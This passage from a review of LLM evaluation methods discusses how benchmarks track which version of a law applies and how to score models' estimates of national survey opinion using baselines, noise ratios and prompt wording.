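Five of the nine benchmarks that record a version of the law are recent studies of time in law. The audit concludes that none of the 53 benchmarks grades a model on the version it applied, which is true of the older ones but not of some of the newest. Prior and colleagues, whose German questions are on the list, had their grading model give a separate mark for applying the right version. TALD-Bench, a Chinese benchmark on the list, gives no credit for the right provision in the wrong version.

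### When the older law still governs

Giving the model the newest text can fail, as the sister's claim shows. The date of the events usually determines which version of the law applies, as in Korean criminal cases, although newer law can sometimes apply to earlier events, for instance to fill a gap in the old law or to protect people's rights better.

This is also a weakness of NitiBench+, which selects the text in force on the date of the decision. This made no difference in the sister's case, which ended before the amendment. If the court had ruled in 2016 on a death in 2013, the benchmark would have stored the new text, although the old text probably governed the claim. The paper doesn't report how many items this affects.

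*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TALD-Bench, which tests whether LLMs choose correctly between old and new law. It contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, all issued after the Civil Code took effect. The courts applied the Code in half of the cases. In the other half, they applied earlier statutes because the events predated it. For example, a court in 2023 might have to rule on a loan guarantee from 2016.

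The model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and lists the provisions that apply. Its score is

score = provisions listed in the right version / provisions listed by the model, the court or both

Huang and colleagues tested nine models on four random samples of 100 cases from each half. With their reasoning modes on, all nine scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% came from the opposite mistake. GPT-5 had the same weakness on the Korean timing questions in CALRK-Bench.

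New-law and old-law cases need separate scores, because the average depends on the mix. A model that scores 70% on new-law cases and 25% on old-law cases averages 47.5% on TALD-Bench, which has equal numbers of each. On a test with one old-law case in ten, it would average 65.5%, and its weakness on old law would be hard to see.

The models don't seem to have failed mainly because they didn't know the old law. When shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law. These results suggest that the models had much of the knowledge they failed to use, but because the tests were short and multiple-choice, they don't prove that a model could recall an old provision unaided.

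Results with simple hints support that explanation. One hint drew attention to the timing of events and whether a law applies retroactively, without indicating which version to choose. On old-law cases, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 14% to between 47% and 50%, and GPT-5.4's, at its highest reasoning setting, from 24% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less, rising from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. A longer hint that explained the rules raised one Qwen model's score from 3% to 51%. Without hints, models that did well on general reasoning tests did hardly any better here than others, but the relationship was much stronger with hints.

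But the hint experiment covered only old-law cases. A hint that just made models apply older statutes more often would produce the same gains and would lower scores on new-law cases. An evaluator has to test hints on both kinds of case to rule this out. The nine models also predate Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the exact scores may no longer hold.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of nine Chinese tasks on dates and deadlines in law, also shows that models have difficulty recalling versions of a statute. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average of the eight models tested, 84.57%. It put the events of a case in order 98% of the time and could tell whether a given version of a statute was in force on a given date 93% of the time. But when it had to name the version in force on a given date, it was right only 61% of the time, and no other model did better on this task.

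Giving a model the right version of a law works better than relying on its memory. For the German questions, Prior and colleagues built a search system that took the date from the question and excluded every version not in force on that date. On questions governed by an older version, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory and about 80% with this system. The figure from memory is probably too low, because the prompt instructed the model to rely only on the legal texts provided, and none were provided in that condition. The model refused to answer 25 of the 113 questions.

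Ordinary web search was less reliable. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 64% on the same questions, but GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than it did from memory. Average scores with web search were also 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages.

Cymbler and colleagues report an even larger benefit from filtering by date. On 209 questions about French tax, models averaged 2.7% with a search over the current code and 98.3% with a search over dated versions. The first figure is low largely because they kept only questions that no model had answered from memory and whose answers, with one exception, were absent from the current text. The 98.3% is more informative, although 84% of the questions named the article to look up, which made the search easier.

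### How to maintain a legal reference

An evaluator can prevent much of this by attaching dates to both the question and the answer. The answer to "Can a tenant object to an eviction by email?" becomes outdated when the law changes. Asking "Could a tenant in Germany object by email on 20 February 2025?" normally avoids this, because later amendments rarely apply to that day. The table shows what to store, using one of the questions by Prior and colleagues.

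| What to store | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 20 February 2025, when the tenant emailed an objection | Usually decides which version applies |
| Provision and version | Section 574b(1) of the German Civil Code, in effect from 1 January 2025 | Distinguishes it from older text with the same number |
| Reference answer | The objection is valid in form, because an email is enough | Target for scoring |
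| Earlier version and its answer | Before 2025 the law required a signed document, so an email was invalid | Reveals whether a wrong answer came from old law |
| Date of the last check | The last day on which someone compared the stored text with the current one | Shows how far to trust an undated question |

For a decided case, the date of the decision belongs in the record as well, separately from the date of the event.

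Users mostly ask about current law, and dated questions alone would test only legal history. An evaluator therefore also needs undated questions and has to recheck them. When a rule changes, the evaluator can keep the old question by adding a date to it, and write a new question for the new rule. To avoid outdated law, NitiBench limited its tax section to rulings since 2021 that agreed with the latest code. None of those citations has become outdated so far, but the restriction left only 50 questions.

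Some expiry dates are known in advance. The French tax collection, for example, includes provisions that have already passed but take effect as late as 2031. For most other changes, a program can compare the stored wording with the current wording and flag any difference. A lawyer then decides whether the rule changed or only the words. For a benchmark of 1,000 items that cite three provisions each, the program would flag about 34 items a year at the rate found in NitiBench. If 56% of them involved a changed rule, about 19 would need a new answer. Reviewing and updating these items would be a small task compared with building the benchmark. Comparing texts will not reveal a court ruling that reinterprets an unchanged provision, or a new exception in another statute, so someone must check for those separately.

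All this depends on access to old versions of the law. Britain, Australia and Canada publish statutes as they stood on past dates, and an official French service returns the full history of an article. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections of Thai law. They argue that a fair benchmark should come with its full collection of versions, but they have not released theirs. They do provide both versions of the sections that courts cited in 498 public cases.

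Gaps in a list of amendments can mislead a language model that uses the list to check whether a law is still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, whose publisher records exactly which document replaced which. They showed models an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the opening summaries of the old and new documents. In some tests, they deleted the replacement from a record and added a line from that record, which made the old standard appear to be in force.

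| Model | Replaced standards caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the record was correct, the models caught nearly every replaced standard, but so did a simple lookup alone. It is therefore better to run the lookup and the model separately, without showing the model the record. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four, but it also brought back false alarms. Replaced statutes may be harder to spot than these replaced standards, because a new standard often repeats the title and summary of the old one.

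Where no up-to-date text exists, someone has to merge each amendment into the statute, which lawyers call consolidation. Models are unreliable at this too. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on German law in which GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, produced merged text that exactly matched the reference text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of several amendments. Newer models may do better. The merged texts were at least 93% similar to the correct ones on average, but even small errors matter because a single changed cross-reference can remove a buyer's protection.

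Older software that follows fixed rules can do much of the merging where amendments follow a standard form. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) describes a tool that automates 93% of the merging operations that people had done by hand. The German figures count whole texts, so they are not directly comparable. If each operation had a 93% chance of success, all ten operations in a text that needed ten would succeed only 48% of the time. Some of the remaining French amendments were ambiguous even to human readers. An evaluator should use a published consolidated text where there is one, and otherwise have a lawyer compare the merged text with the original amendment before any reference answer relies on it.

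## Testing a model against the references

An evaluator who has reference answers still has to get comparable answers from the model. Suppose the question is whether Kenyans consider divorce morally unacceptable, as 30% did in Pew's 2025 survey. The evaluator names Kenya and the year, chooses a language, and asks something like "What percentage of adults in Kenya would choose each of these answers?" The evaluator repeats the request several times with the options in different orders, averages the replies, and measures how far the average is from the survey's response distribution. The evaluator finally compares that distance with the one a model could reach without knowing anything about Kenya. A legal test works similarly, with a jurisdiction and the date of the events in place of the country and the survey year.

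Asking a model for percentages is usually better than asking it for a single answer many times and counting the results. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, 2026) point out that variation in a model's repeated answers need not resemble disagreement among people. They asked four models for percentages and averaged ten replies to each question. For tests that use single answers, Libovický (*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, 2026) recommends dozens of samples.

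Naming the year makes the question precise, but models may not use the year. When Daryani and colleagues named a country without a year, the models' answers were closest, on average, to survey results 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest ones. Adding the year of the latest survey barely changed the error.

### The country as user, role or forecast

The different ways a prompt can mention a country are not equivalent. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three of them with a prompt that changed only the language. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, for 13 language and country pairs, such as Arabic and Jordan or Spanish and Mexico.

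The first wording presents the country as the user's ("I am from Jordan"). The second gives the model a role ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), and the third asks for a forecast ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"). The score is

alignment = distance(plain English reply, survey) − distance(reply to the tested prompt, survey)

A positive score means that the tested prompt brought the answer closer to the survey than the same question in English with no country.

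| Model | Language only | Country as user | Country as role | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The forecast wording did best for every model except Claude, for which all three wordings gave about the same result. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it did better than the role wording in all 13 pairs, but it reduced GPT-5.4's original distance from the survey by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because the model had to pick one option, while the reference was a whole distribution. For example, if a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is at a distance of 0.5.

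Low scores in the "user" column are not necessarily errors. Someone who mentions being from Jordan has not asked what Jordanians think, and a developer may want the model to give a Jordanian and a Canadian the same answer. The forecast is the right wording for a test of knowledge because it is the only one that matches what the survey measured. The study may even understate the forecast's advantage, because every prompt ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view", which contradicts a request to predict someone else's view.

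Gains were largest for countries whose answers differ visibly from typical English-language ones. Three of the models forecast Jordan best, while GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Religion was the easiest topic, and trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and underestimated it in China. Training for a particular language did not help much. Jais, a small Arabic model, scored −0.022 on forecasts for the three Arab countries, while the four larger models scored between 0.036 and 0.121.

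Refusals make the models harder to compare. Gemini gave a usable answer to 79% of the forecast questions and GPT-5.4 to 97%, so Gemini's lead of 0.002 is not meaningful. The study's 21,008 responses work out to one for each combination of model, question, country and wording. That is enough to estimate the overall averages, but a gain of 0.010 for one country could easily be noise.

### Telling signal from noise

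Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much a model's answer changes when nothing important about the question does. They tested a dozen models on ten questions about values. They asked each question ten times in the same words with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. They also tried 30 versions of the instructions that came before the question, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For model m and question q, they calculated

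noise-to-signal ratio(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q)

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. The first is calculated across the repeats, the second across the rewordings, and the third across the different models' average answers.

Suppose a model answers a question on a scale from 1 to 10. Over ten repeats it says 7 five times and 8 five times, a standard deviation of 0.5. When the question is reworded, half its answers are 6 and half are 8, a standard deviation of 1. Adding the two gives a total noise of 1.5. If three models average 4, 7 and 10 on this question, the standard deviation between them is 2.45, and the ratio of noise to that figure is 0.61. If they average 6, 7 and 8, the standard deviation is 0.82 and the ratio is 1.84, so a single answer can't reliably distinguish this model from the others.

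The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored (42%). The worst ratio was 5.56, for an Arabic-focused model asked about abortion. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for GPT-4o-mini, so a larger model was not necessarily steadier.

The 42% is the share of cases in which noise hides differences between models, not cultural differences between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad asked models for the answer of an average or typical human being, and used survey data from 88 countries only to draw the map on which they placed the models. Because the "signal" is the difference between models, the ratio rises when models agree, even if they agree because they are all correct. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 from conclusions about culture, but in a test against reference answers this could remove good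 items. For conditioned questions, it makes more sense to divide the noise by the spread between countries' survey averages. If that spread were 2 points in the example, the ratio would be 0.75.

The size of the noise is also uncertain. If the two sources of noise are independent, adding their standard deviations overstates the total, and the correct figure in the example is 1.1, not 1.5. On the other hand, the study recorded no seed noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed.

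Averaging removes much of this noise. In the example, the average over 30 independent rewordings would have an error of about 1/√30, or 0.18 points. Averaging probably also explains why shuffling the answer options had so little effect in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025). After the shuffle, the models' scores for different countries still correlated with the original scores at 0.966 or more. Those scores were averages over 144 questions, and the models stated percentages instead of choosing one option.

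Averaging over rewordings of a prompt cannot remove an error that they all share. Friendly and combative prompts both moved the models, on average, towards more secular and self-expressive values. One small model, Mistral-7B, moved 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries. An evaluator should therefore choose the tone before seeing any results and also report results for at least one other tone.

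A stable model can also be inaccurate. Qwen2.5-3B never exceeded a ratio of 1, but its position was so extreme that it fell outside the published map. Refusals also need separate treatment. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, which should not be scored as perfect consistency.

### What the prompt language adds

Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether language brings models closer to a population's opinions. Liu and colleagues report that asking in a country's own language moved models closer to its opinions in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that being better at a language does not reliably bring a model closer to its speakers' opinions.

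Liu and colleagues changed the language of the prompt and kept the model the same, while Rystrøm and colleagues compared models with different levels of skill in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, the more skilled ones matched local opinion better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was negative. Prompting a model in Dutch can still bring it closer to Dutch opinion, even if models with better Dutch are no closer. The evidence on OpenAI's models is also limited, because the study included only three, the newest of them GPT-4o.

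Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect than a reader might assume from "82%". Their score is one minus the earth mover's distance, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Prompt | China, average of eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of eight models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
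| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, switching to the local language helped about as much as naming the country in English, and doing both helped more. But for GPT-5, the strongest model, naming the country produced most of the improvement, and switching the language as well added almost nothing. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, using 332,640 responses by ten models in 11 languages. They found that naming the culture improved the match more than changing the language did, and that combining the two was no better than naming the culture in English.

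Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit from changing only the prompt's language, perhaps partly because they compared the model's answers to a Spanish prompt with those of everyone who had taken the survey in Spanish, in any country. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, mostly chose languages associated with one country, such as Japanese and Korean.

The clearest test compares countries that share a language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday behaviours, such as laughing or flirting in a particular situation. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of four recent models reproduced the difference between their ratings, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

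Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. The models' answers differed more between countries in these languages than in English, but the extra differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency on political questions. The gap between the models' answers in two languages was wide on some topics and narrowed or reversed on others.

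An evaluator should always name the country and treat the language as a second condition, reported separately. If the survey organisation has published its questionnaire in the local language, that wording is better than a new translation because it is what respondents answered.

### Baselines and ceilings

A model can score highly on a country without using information specific to that country. Rystrøm and colleagues calculated the share of people in favour on each of a range of topics in the countries they studied. For most pairs of countries, these shares correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that gave American opinion for every country would therefore seem quite accurate for most of the others.

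Eriksson and colleagues avoided this by taking one behaviour at a time and testing how well models predicted which societies accept it more. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, and the differences the models predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The survey's samples were mostly students and not nationally representative, which may account for some of the mismatch. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, the correlation with students' answers was still only 0.30.

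The simplest baseline is the average of all the other countries. For country c, question q and option o, with C countries in the survey,

baseline(o | q, c) = [1 / (C − 1)] × Σ P(o | q, k)

where the sum runs over every country k except c. Leaving out c matters, because otherwise the baseline contains part of the answer. Each country counts equally here, so that India and China don't dominate.

Strong models can do worse than such a baseline. When Liu and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 without naming a country, its answers were further from opinion in most countries than the average human distribution was. Daryani and colleagues placed 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of values, where countries lie 0.40 from the global centre on average. Without a country in the prompt, the models' error was 0.49 to 0.62, so placing every country at the centre would have been more accurate. Naming the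 country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. This is good evidence that the models have some information about these countries, at least on the prominent issues behind the map, such as religion and abortion. They seem to have much less information about the everyday norms that Eriksson and colleagues tested.

The evaluator also needs a ceiling, because even a perfect model will not match a sample exactly. To estimate it, the evaluator randomly splits a country's respondents in half, calculates the response distribution for each half, and measures the distance between them. Averaging the distances over many random splits gives a steadier figure. If interviewers worked in clusters, such as villages or districts, each cluster should stay in one half.

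The distance between halves is larger than the error a perfect model would have, because each half is small. For a true share p and N respondents in a simple random sample,

typical gap between the halves = 2 × √[p(1 − p) / N]

The typical split-half distance is twice the typical error of the full sample. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.5, the split-half distance is 3.2 percentage points and the full-sample error is 1.6. The evaluator can therefore halve the split-half distance to estimate the smallest error to expect. This works for total variation and earth mover's distance because both grow in proportion to the gaps between the distributions.

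The baseline and ceiling combine into one score:

skill = (baseline distance − model distance) / (baseline distance − ceiling distance)

Suppose a model's average distance from Kenyan opinion is 0.12, the baseline's is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.02. The model's similarity is 0.88, only 0.08 higher than that of the baseline, which ignores Kenya. The model's skill is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, so it closes less than half the gap between the baseline and perfect knowledge of Kenyan opinion.

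The ceiling for a model's score depends on what is being tested. When Rystrøm and colleagues resampled human answers, each country correlated with itself at only 0.66 to 0.84, which is lower than many of the correlations between different countries. The resamples were probably much smaller than the full surveys, so these figures would be too low a ceiling for a comparison with a full survey. For predictions about individuals, the ceiling is how consistently a person answers the same question twice. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study that used this ceiling for models of 1,052 Americans. The models based on interviews came close to it, and those based only on demographic details did worse.

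Legal tests need a baseline too, and the obvious one is the answer that most jurisdictions share. In one test of unemployment law, a tool that answered "true" for every state was right on 71% of the questions.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

Survey respondents usually choose from fixed options, but people rarely give a chatbot options to choose from. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested whether this difference affects models' answers. They had five models answer as a person from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States in four formats: multiple choice, multiple choice with the options reversed, an open question that demanded a clear stance, and an open question that did not. GPT-4o then assigned each open answer to the nearest survey option. Its choices agreed with the researchers' own reading in about 96% of 200 answers.

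DeepSeek-R1 matched German answers on seven of ten World Values Survey questions with the options in their original order, but on only four with the order reversed. The sample is small, but the wording was otherwise the same. Shuffling the options between repeats is an easy precaution.

Kabir and colleagues also conclude that models match people better when they answer freely, but the evidence for this is weak. Ordinary multiple choice gave the best exact match in 20% of cases with prompts in the local language and 33% with prompts in English, while each of the four formats would come first about 25% of the time by chance. In the published table for Bangladesh, the Bengali scores for three of the formats repeat the English scores, shifted by one column, for all five models, which looks like a copying error.

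In the freest open-question format, 5% of the answers for Germany and 7% for the United States fitted no survey option, so multiple choice could not have produced them. Most of these answers were about God and abortion. One, for example, described faith as a private matter. Kabir and colleagues think these answers reflect German and American individualism, but they could equally result from training models to avoid controversy.

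Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed that some models switched between human and machine perspectives when the prompt didn't tell them to answer as a human. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", the second with the explanation that an AI needs none.

When a reference answer comes from a closed survey question, the model should see the same options the respondents saw, because the percentages depend on those options. Open questions are more useful for finding errors that the options hide, such as a stereotyped explanation for a correct percentage. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) adds that open questions help when researchers don't yet know the full range of possible answers.

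### What a survey score predicts

A good score on questions that name a country is evidence that a model can answer a user who asks what Kenyans think about divorce. It is weaker evidence about how the model answers a Kenyan who asks for advice without mentioning Kenya. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. To find out what such users receive, an evaluator has to test prompts that don't name a country and report those results separately.

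Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), the study of five OpenAI models that Nguyen and Ahmad partly replicated, warned against generalising from survey questions to wider use. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire results with a profile based on 104 real requests for advice or discussion, and concluded that the questionnaires misrepresent how models behave. The comparison used a fixed set of candidate replies, so it also differed from free conversation. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) added a simulated hiring task to standard cultural questionnaires and found that small changes in method could greatly change the conclusions.

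*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested advice directly by giving three models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?", and comparing how individualistic the replies were with World Values Survey results for ten countries. These prompts are much closer to ordinary use than survey questions are, but a gap between the advice and the survey shows only that the advice departs from average opinion, not that it is bad. It is more informative to collect real requests and check the factual claims in the replies, such as a claim that most Kenyans would condemn a divorce, against survey data.
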